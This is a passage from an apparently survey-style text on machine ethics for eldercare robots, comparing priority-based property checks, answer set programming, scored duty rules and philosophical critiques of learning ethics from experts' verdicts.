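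Each property has a priority, and some properties are hard, meaning that properties with lower priorities cannot outweigh them. In the example list, protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respecting autonomy 70, avoiding manipulation 60, telling the truth 50, protecting privacy 40 and keeping commitments 30. Non-discrimination is a hard property. The numbers only rank the properties, so 100 does not mean twice as important as 50.

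To compare two actions, the program follows these steps:

1. If only one action violates a hard property, reject that action.
2. Otherwise, count the properties that each action violates at the highest priority. The action with fewer violations wins.
3. If the counts are equal, move to the next priority and count again.
4. If the counts are equal at every priority, report that the ethical model does not decide.

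Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is hiding. Telling the truth endangers a life, and lying violates truthfulness. The actions differ at priority 100, so the program selects the lie. No rule makes an exception to truthfulness, and the output still lists the lie as a violation. The action rules also keep overridden duties on record.

If the patient in situation C badly needs her medicine, seeking a task would violate the property of avoiding serious harm. Warning her would violate only autonomy, so the program chooses the warning at priority 90. If the tablets were for a mild headache, missing them would not count as serious harm, so warning her would be the worse action and the robot would leave her alone.

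The program handles the choice between warning and notifying the overseer less well. Both intrude on the patient's autonomy, so each violates that property once, and the program reports a tie unless they differ on another property. In the eldercare matrix, warning scores −1 and notifying scores −2, which decides between them. A designer could break the tie by treating the notification as a breach of privacy, but the actual objection is that notifying intrudes more on the patient's autonomy.

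Larger differences can disappear in the same way. An action that endangers one person and an action that endangers fifty each count as one violation of the property of protecting life. The comparison then moves to lower-priority properties, where a small breach of privacy could decide which action is preferred. A designer could add separate properties for different numbers of people, but would have to choose the thresholds.

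In return, the comparison, unlike the eldercare robot's clauses, can never produce a cycle. It orders actions first by whether they violate a hard property and then by their counts at each level, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter.

Drechsler and Plump work through five examples: lying to save a life, disclosing private information to prevent serious harm, two actions with identical violations, discrimination that avoids a minor inconvenience, and manipulative advice. They report no benchmark or user test. They supplied the priorities and violations themselves, so the examples show that the comparison works as designed, but not that it would be suitable for use in a hospital or a home.

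When the program cannot decide, Drechsler and Plump suggest that a person choose, that the designers add a property, or that the system use a non-ethical goal to break the tie. They object to arbitrary tie-breaking because it would make the ethical model appear more certain than it is. Undecided cases could also become training examples after a teacher reviews them.

Their proposals for later versions include properties about sequences, written in a language modelled on one engineers use to check computer hardware. One such property would require authorisation before any dangerous action. For Mrs A, a similar property could forbid examining her without her prior consent. Suppose the program compared three plans: examine her without asking, do nothing, or ask first and examine her if she agrees. The first would violate the consent property and the second would endanger her life, so the program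 would choose to ask her. It would not need a separate rule creating a duty to ask, but someone would have to supply the three plans.

Drechsler and Plump also propose using a language model to translate policy documents into properties. Formal tools would check the draft for errors and contradictions, and experts would approve it before the program used it. This would save work, but checking for contradictions won't catch every mistake. For example, a language model might translate a guideline that staff should follow up refused medication as "never leave a refusal unanswered". That property contradicts nothing, but it makes no exception for a patient who has already explained her decision twice. An expert would have to notice the omission.

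### Answer set programming

Answer set programming is a form of logic programming in which a rule can depend on the absence of information. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) recommend it for ethics because ethical rules allow exceptions and people can read the rules directly. A solver applies the rules to compute "answer sets", which are sets of conclusions consistent with one another. A set of rules may have one answer set, several or none.

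These two rules express the conflict in situation C:

- warn ← refused, not leave alone
- leave alone ← refused, not warn

Here "not" means that the program cannot derive the statement. The rules have two answer sets, one in which the robot warns the patient and one in which it leaves her alone, much like the two defensible conclusions about Nixon. If the designer deletes "not leave alone" from the first rule, the program derives the warning from the refusal. The warning then blocks the second rule, so only the answer set with the warning is left. The priority of harm over autonomy is part of the premises, without a separate ranking.

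Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, used this method to monitor customer service chats. In their example, a customer asks about a product's features, and the assistant replies that it is environmentally friendly. The company's code treats such slogans as manipulative when they have nothing to do with the question. The system has learned this rule:

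unethical(answer) ← sensitive slogan(answer), not relevant(answer)

The system has no information that the slogan is relevant, so it labels the answer unethical and alerts the assistant. If someone adds that the slogan is relevant, the system withdraws the label.

When no rule covers an answer, a human expert labels it ethical or unethical. A learning algorithm then uses inductive logic programming, as the Andersons did for their principle, to derive a new rule from the label and the background knowledge. The learned rule can contain an exception, as the rule about slogans does.

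The default in that rule is risky because the program assumes an answer is irrelevant when it has no information about its relevance. If a customer asked whether the product is environmentally friendly, the program would flag a truthful answer unless someone had recorded that it was relevant. This may be acceptable for an alert that a supervisor can dismiss, but it would be more serious if the system blocked answers automatically, which Dyoub and colleagues mention as a possible extension.

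They tested the prototype on only a very small set of examples and reported no accuracy figures. They attributed this to a lack of data and set up a website to collect unethical scenarios. Their program for translating chat into logic also handled only simple sentences. The published example therefore shows how the parts fit together but doesn't establish how often the system would judge real conversations correctly.

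### Comparing the formalisms

| Formalism | Degrees of duty satisfaction | Source of priorities | Ties | Adding an exception | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored action rules | From −2 to +2 for each duty | Clauses learned from ethicists' verdicts | Each action is preferable to the other; the order of the list may decide | New perception and new scores | Worked situations; ethicists agreed with 88% of answers from related principles |
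| Defeasible logic | None | Designer | No obligation either way | One rule and one ranking | Two case studies |
| Horty's theories with reinforcement learning | None | Judge's corrections | Random choice | One rule and one ranking, which a correction can supply | Simulated bridges |
| Formal Raising | Violated or not | Order declared by the developer | Reported as undecided | Change which properties the action violates | Five worked examples |
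| Answer set programming | None | Premises of the rules | Several answer sets | One rule, if the main rule has a suitable "not" condition | Very small set of chat examples |

The tests measure different things, so they cannot show which formalism makes better decisions. Dargasz's experiments test behaviour most extensively, but only in a world of a few grid squares. The Andersons' comparison with ethicists is closer to a test of moral judgment.

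Rules without scores can still reflect differences of degree if the designer puts them in the premises. For example, "life-saving medicine refused ⇒ warn" could rank above the autonomy rule and "vitamin refused ⇒ warn" below it. Such rules are easy to read for one duty with two levels. With seven duties and five possible values for each, a designer would soon have to write and rank hundreds of rules. The learned principle covers many of those combinations with ten clauses.

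The treatment of ties matters most when the robot must act unsupervised. A robot that chooses at random still acts, and a judge can correct it afterwards, but it may treat the same patient differently in identical situations. Defeasible logic and Formal Raising avoid an arbitrary choice, which is better when somebody is available to decide. For a care robot alone with a patient at night, the designer would need to add a safe fallback, such as notifying the overseer.

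An exception can remove one duty without adding another that the situation requires. In the case of the contaminated tablets, a designer using defeasible logic could add "tablets recalled ⇒ no obligation to warn" and rank it above the harm rule. The robot would stop warning the patient, but the task rule would then apply and the robot would look for something else to do. The patient would still have no usable medicine, so the designer would need another rule to make the robot notify someone.

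With scored rules, the ethicist might change the warning's value for avoiding harm from +1 to −1 and leave the other scores in C unchanged. Notifying the overseer would then score 2 points better than warning on avoiding harm and 1 point worse on autonomy. Clause u7 covers this difference, so the principle would rank notifying above warning without a new rule about whom to call. The scores take more work to supply, but they also determine what the robot should do instead of warning.

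A designer could combine the two approaches by writing the scores as a default with an exception, as the decision tree already allows:

- medication refused ⇒ warn : avoid harm +1
- medication refused, tablets recalled ⇒ warn : avoid harm −1

The designer adds the exception in one line, as in defeasible logic, and the principle still compares all six actions.

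## Objections to duty scores and to expert judgment as their source

If a pharmacy recalls the tablets, a designer can change the score for a warning from +1 to −1 in one line, but someone has to judge that −1 is right. For the eldercare robot, ethicists make these judgments. Some critics object to relying on expert opinion at all. Others doubt that whole numbers can express the experts' judgments, or that a duty favours the same kind of action in every case.

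### Opinion and justification

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, agree with the Andersons that a machine should follow principles and that utilitarianism alone doesn't protect individuals. But they object to deriving the principles from ethicists' intuitions, because an intuition is not an argument and a program that learns from intuitions inherits any flaws in them.

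Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, connect this objection to the gap between "is" and "ought". The fact that people behave in racist ways does not imply that they ought to. Likewise, the fact that ethicists believe the health worker should accept this refusal does not imply that the worker should.

The Andersons can answer that their training cases are moral claims, not reports about ethicists. They endorse the claim "The worker should accept this refusal," for example, and moral claims can support a moral principle. They could also add the premise that careful ethicists are usually right. Kim and colleagues concede that a general moral premise can connect facts about ethicists' judgments to a moral principle, but they ask what justifies that premise. The dispute therefore depends on how reliable ethicists' judgments are.

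Hooker and Kim cite a review as evidence that professionals' intuitions are no better than other people's, but they acknowledge that it examines whether ethicists live by their beliefs. That is weak evidence, since someone can judge well and behave badly. Kim and colleagues make a more direct claim, citing five papers, that bias and irrelevant factors affect ethicists' judgments about cases as much as lay people's. If so, the Andersons lose their main reason for preferring ethicists, that long thought about ethics produces expertise.

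GenEth gives some protection, because an ethicist swayed by the wording of one case may contradict an earlier verdict. But an ethicist who always gives too little weight to patients' wishes would still produce a consistent principle.

Hooker and Kim also find it inconsistent to build machines that avoid human error and then train them on human intuition. The Andersons respond in a joint paper, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). They argue that people often act unethically because they evolved to favour themselves and their own group, a bias that a machine need not have. This is a good answer for errors of self-interest, since an ethicist gains nothing from a stranger's refusal of medicine, but it doesn't address errors that a disinterested ethicist also makes.

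### Formal tests for reasons

Hooker and Kim's alternative starts from the idea that people act for reasons. An action plan has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Its premises are only the conditions that the agent, here the programmer rather than the machine, takes to justify the action. A 2018 action rule has a similar form, but its premises list everything the robot perceives.

If certain reasons justify an action for one person, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. A plan must therefore pass three tests:

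- **Generalisation.** The agent must be able to believe, rationally, that the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons acted on them. A thief takes a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone in his position did the same, shops would lock up their watches and he could not get away with it.
- **Joint autonomy.** The plan must not interfere with other people's coherent plans. Pulling a woman off an empty street interferes with her plan to cross when no cars are coming. Pulling her out of the way of a car she hasn't noticed does not, because she never planned to cross in front of one.
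- **Utility.** Among the plans that pass the other tests, the agent must choose one that it can rationally believe produces at least as much good as any other.

Kim and colleagues write the first test as:

◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here C(a) stands for agent a's reasons and A(a) for the action. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The formula comes from ethics, but finding out whether it is true requires observation, such as asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft.

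The agent must state its reasons as generally as it holds them. Otherwise an ambulance driver could justify using his siren on the grounds that he is late for a meeting with his boss and the traffic is heavy. Few drivers are in that position, so sirens would still work if all of them used one. But if he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real reason is that he is in a hurry. That reason fails the test because sirens would stop working if every driver in a hurry used one.

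Hooker and Kim apply the tests to an example from the Andersons. A patient refuses medicine that would make him a little more comfortable, and the system can notify a supervisor or not. Notifying scores (0, +1, −2) on harm, benefit and autonomy, and not notifying scores (0, −1, +2). The Andersons, following the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, hold that the system should not notify.

Hooker and Kim reject the score of −2. The patient may prefer that the supervisor not know, but this preference isn't a plan, and notifying the supervisor doesn't stop the patient from doing anything he planned to do. Hooker and Kim also assume that notifying does more good and that neither option fails the generalisation test. On those assumptions, their tests imply that the system should notify the supervisor, which reverses the Andersons' verdict.

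They then suppose that notification costs the patient privileges he wants to use. In that case they defend this rule:

patient has consented to notification, medication not taken ⇒ notify

The rule doesn't affect patients who take their medicine. Patients who consented and then refuse their medicine cannot coherently plan to keep the privileges, because they agreed to lose them if they refused. Without the consent condition, the rule would interfere with the plans of patients who never agreed. The consent must also be informed, and patients need a realistic alternative to giving it.

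This point about consent is the most useful part of the critique, and scored rules can accommodate it. Notifying scores −2 on autonomy in situations B and D, but none of the robot's ten perceptions records whether the patient agreed to notification. A designer could add that perception, and the ethicist could raise the score for patients who had agreed.

The claim about preferences is less convincing. Telling a supervisor about a refusal that a patient wanted to keep private may wrong the patient even if all her plans remain intact. Under the three tests, this wrong can count only as lost utility, for example if the disclosure upsets her.

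The autonomy test also ignores degrees of risk. In a driving example from Kim and colleagues, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another vehicle follows close behind. Braking passes the test because the driver behind might avoid a crash, even if that is improbable. Not braking fails because it is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans. The verdict is sensible, but braking would pass whether the risk of a crash was 1% or 99%. Duty scores can at least distinguish a slight danger from a serious one.

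Hooker and Kim say their method needs human judgment only in matters of fact. But a programmer still has to decide how general someone's real reasons are and what counts as interference, a concept they don't analyse. People who disagree about notifying the supervisor could easily disagree about these questions too. Their critique exposes a gap in the Andersons' justification, but their alternative also depends on contestable judgments, and neither paper reports a working machine.

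### Acting only where ethicists agree

Anderson and Anderson respond to doubts about expert judgment in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. They argue that ethics seems more contested than it is because people discuss hard cases and forget settled ones. They also think it would be unwise to let machines act autonomously where ethicists cannot agree.

Hooker and Kim object that a machine may have to choose anyway, since not choosing is also a choice. Erica Neely, a philosopher who contributed to the joint paper by Poulsen and colleagues, similarly argues that people cannot postpone decisions until ethicists settle on a theory, and neither can the machines they put in the same situations.

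Each side is right about a different stage. Before anyone installs a robot, its maker can keep it out of a contested field and leave the work to nurses. Once the robot is in a patient's home, it may meet a disputed case in a field that seemed settled, and doing nothing will have consequences too. Calling a person won't always avoid the dispute, because in the example about the supervisor, that call is the disputed action.

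An advisory system avoids this difficulty, and Anderson and colleagues gave this as one reason for starting with MedEthEx, which can leave a hard decision to the health worker who consulted it.

Agreement also doesn't prove that the ethicists are right. Agreement is better evidence when people with different theories reach the same verdict independently than when they rely on the same authorities. For MedEthEx, Anderson and colleagues drew on the intuitions of Buchanan and Brock and of their project's ethicist, whose views they describe as reflecting a general consensus. Hooker and Kim checked Buchanan and Brock's book for an argument that notifying the supervisor violates autonomy, and report finding only the two bioethicists' opinion.

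### A utilitarian robot

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) argue that a robot could reach the right verdict in the Andersons' healthcare example without a list of duties. They defend satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism, which counts only happiness as good in itself, judges each act by its consequences, and accepts a good enough result instead of requiring the best.

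In a manuscript of *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, they give the argument as follows:

1. People have a single overriding duty, which is to bring about enough expected welfare.
2. Whatever duties people have, artificial agents have too.
3. So bringing about enough expected welfare is also the single overriding duty of an artificial agent.

Most opponents would reject the first premise. Lucas and Comstock answer some objections to it, but they openly assume that consequences determine what is right.

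HedonMed is an imagined robot that, with enough time and information, would calculate which actions produce enough welfare. Otherwise it would follow rules of thumb, such as that patients should take the medicine their doctor prescribes. HedonMed would respect autonomy because people are happier when they feel in control of their lives.

Suppose Edith is an hour late with her medicine and can safely wait. A reminder now would annoy her for no benefit, so HedonMed and the Andersons' EthEl would both remind her only once the delay became dangerous.

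These matching verdicts show that a robot can decide this case without a list of duties. They don't show which theory is right, because any theory that gives weight to both Edith's health and her wishes would probably lead to the same verdict. They also don't independently support utilitarianism, since Lucas and Comstock acknowledge that both robots would start from values based on expert intuitions.

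A case where the theories disagree would be a better test, and the MedEthEx training set probably contains one. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic for religious reasons, and the ethicists would accept his refusal. Lucas and Comstock say that EthEl never overrides a fully autonomous decision, whereas HedonMed would do so on the rare occasions when welfare required it. Because the patient would probably die without the antibiotic, HedonMed seems likely to override his refusal, unless treatment would leave him miserable.

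Their manuscript also describes EthEl as adding up each action's duty values, but the learned clauses do not add them. In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal totals −2 and trying again totals +3, so addition would reverse the ethicists' verdict.

Lucas and Comstock have a stronger point about exceptions. The Andersons favour Ross's theory partly because it allows "needed exceptions", but a utilitarian disputes whether those exceptions are needed. Showing that a theory agrees with expert intuition will not persuade anyone who denies that it must. But HedonMed would also depend on opinion, since Lucas and Comstock expect it to withhold any decision that would offend its users enough to make them switch it off.

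### What one integer leaves out

For each duty, Anderson and colleagues combine an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into one level. A minute of severe pain, a week of mild discomfort and a brief ache in ten patients might all score −1. The principle must then treat them alike, even if ethicists would not. Anderson and colleagues describe using a single level as an initial choice. A designer could record the three factors separately, but would need many more cases to learn how to weigh them against each other.

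Hooker and Kim object to duty scores with a case in which a company uses false testimony to send a manager to prison, which benefits 10,000 other people. If each person's benefit counts as +1, violating the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to rule out the action, although −2 would be enough if only one person benefited.

The objection would succeed against a system that adds its scores, but the Andersons' clauses can protect autonomy whatever the benefit, as the MedEthEx clause "autonomy ≥ +3" does. However, on a scale that ends at +2, whoever scores the case decides how many beneficiaries make a benefit "large", and that decision does not appear in the principle.

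Subtracting scores also assumes that the steps between them are equal. In MedEthEx, −2 on avoiding harm means that the action will likely cause severe preventable harm, −1 means that it will likely cause some preventable harm, and +1 means that it will likely prevent some harm. These definitions don't make the step from −2 to −1 equal to the step from 0 to +1.

Lower bounds are less sensitive than a weighted sum to the numbers chosen for the scores. If we relabel the extreme values for harm and benefit in MedEthEx as ±5 instead of ±2, the differential for accepting the refusal of the antibiotic changes from (−4, −4, +3) to (−10, −10, +3). With weights of 1, 1 and 4, the weighted sum for accepting falls from 4 to −8, which reverses the verdict. The clauses give the same answers in all 18 combinations, provided that duties without a lower bound still have none, because the other bounds only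 have to separate no effect, some effect and a severe effect.

The eldercare principle is more sensitive to the choice of numbers. In situation B, seeking a task ranks above charging, although charging is 2 points better on staying ready. Suppose we relabel mild violations of that duty as −2 instead of −1 and serious ones as −3. The order of the scores is unchanged, but charging is now 3 points better, so clause u9 ranks it above seeking a task. Clause u4 still supports the opposite ranking, so the two actions tie.

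Relearning the clauses from cases on the new scale could fix this, but only if everyone who supplies scores used the same scale. If the project's ethicist graded violations more harshly in the tree's examples than other ethicists did in the principle's cases, the effect would be the same as relabelling.

A differential also does not show where on the scale a difference lies. Reducing a serious violation to a mild one (−2 to −1) and improving a good result (+1 to +2) both count as +1. An ethicist may consider the first more urgent, but no clause can express that unless the designer splits the duty in two.

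MedEthEx defines an action's benefit score relative to the alternative. An action scores −2 if the alternative would probably have made the patient's life much better. With six actions, there is no single alternative to compare against. The eldercare matrices also seem to score actions relative to one another, since seeking a task scores +1 on doing good in B and D and the other five actions score −1. If seeking a task were unavailable, those five scores might have to change, even though the actions' effects on the patient would not.

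### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy, a leading moral particularist, denies that moral thought depends on principles. His main argument relies on holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count for an action in one case, against it in another and not at all in a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's being funny may be a reason to make it, but at a funeral may be a reason not to.

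Ross thought that conflicts between duties require judgment, but that each duty always counts in the same direction. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker describes particularism as a more radical break with single-principle theories than Ross's kind of pluralism. Particularists think the search for basic principles fails however many principles are listed.

A decision tree can accommodate much of the holism. In the reminder moment, when a tablet is due and the patient has had no reminder, reminding her scores +1 on keeping commitments. In situation C, a reminder is still due, but reminding her scores −1 because the robot has already done so. A tree can assign a different matrix to every situation, so it can represent any pattern of reversals among its ten perceptions.

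The clauses cannot change the direction of a duty. They contain only lower bounds, so raising an action's score on one duty can never make the action lose a comparison it would otherwise win. Suppose a resident enjoys humiliating his roommate and asks the robot to repeat an insult. If his enjoyment counts as a benefit, it favours repeating the insult, but a particularist could say that it makes the act worse.

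The ethicist could avoid the bad result by scoring the man's enjoyment as 0 or −1 on doing good. But "good" would then mean enjoyment that deserves to count, and the ethicist would have settled the moral question before using the principle to compare any actions.

Some philosophers sympathetic to particularism could accept this arrangement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some allow that an action's being just always counts in its favour, although Dancy rejects this. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a weaker particularism in which only some considerations can count for an action in some cases and against it in others. The action rules fit that view because they let the way a perception counts vary but keep the way a duty counts fixed.

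The fixed list of perceptions is harder to defend. On one particularist view, a principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If so, any list of perceptions would eventually omit something important, such as whether the tablets have been recalled. Learning is also at risk, because using a tree to score new situations assumes that a perception matters there as it did in the examples.

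The best reply is practical: it is easier to predict what follows from principles than from a particularist's reasons, as a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* observes. In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the roboticist Alan Winfield says that an elderly person should be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine. A predictable robot may be worth having even if it misses some exceptions to its principles, but missing them would still be a moral mistake.

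### Who chooses the perceptions, duties and cases

Designers chose the robot's ten perceptions, and ethicists supply the scores and verdicts. Patients have no part in these choices under either version of the action rules.

One care dilemma shows how much depends on them. An elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. The contributors to Poulsen and colleagues approach the request differently:

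- Adam Poulsen would build the robot to put wellbeing before pleasure.
- The Andersons see a conflict between autonomy and harm in which the doctor's instructions matter. If the doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, the robot should contact her and not bring the wine.
- Neely thinks the answer depends on the robot's purpose. A care robot that the person agreed to have should probably refuse, while a robot that simply replaces its owner's hands should bring the wine. In palliative care, comfort may matter more than health.

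Much of this disagreement concerns which facts matter. The ten perceptions don't include the doctor's instructions about alcohol, the person's consent or the prognosis. A designer who omits the prognosis excludes Neely's answer for palliative care before any ethicist scores the case.

With only a few contributors, we cannot tell how common such disagreement is. The Andersons did count disagreements in their test with five ethicists, but they had already chosen which facts to describe.

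Designers could consult the public instead. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasts GenEth's expert review with the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that collects the public's answers to dilemmas. Those answers vary widely, which makes automated decisions harder to justify. Baldi and colleagues describe a proposed algorithm that learns a model of society's preferences and aggregates them when a dilemma arises. This would take account of patients' and carers' views, but a majority's preference, like an ethicist's verdict, is a fact about opinion. Following the majority could also override a minority, such as patients who refuse medicine for religious reasons.

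Poulsen suggests that designers fix the requirements for safety and wellbeing and let the robot adapt the rest of its behaviour to each person's values. For example, an eldercare robot could ask a patient in advance whom, if anyone, it may notify when she refuses her medicine. Her answer would supply the consent that Hooker and Kim require, and it would let her choose one of the facts that determine what the robot does.
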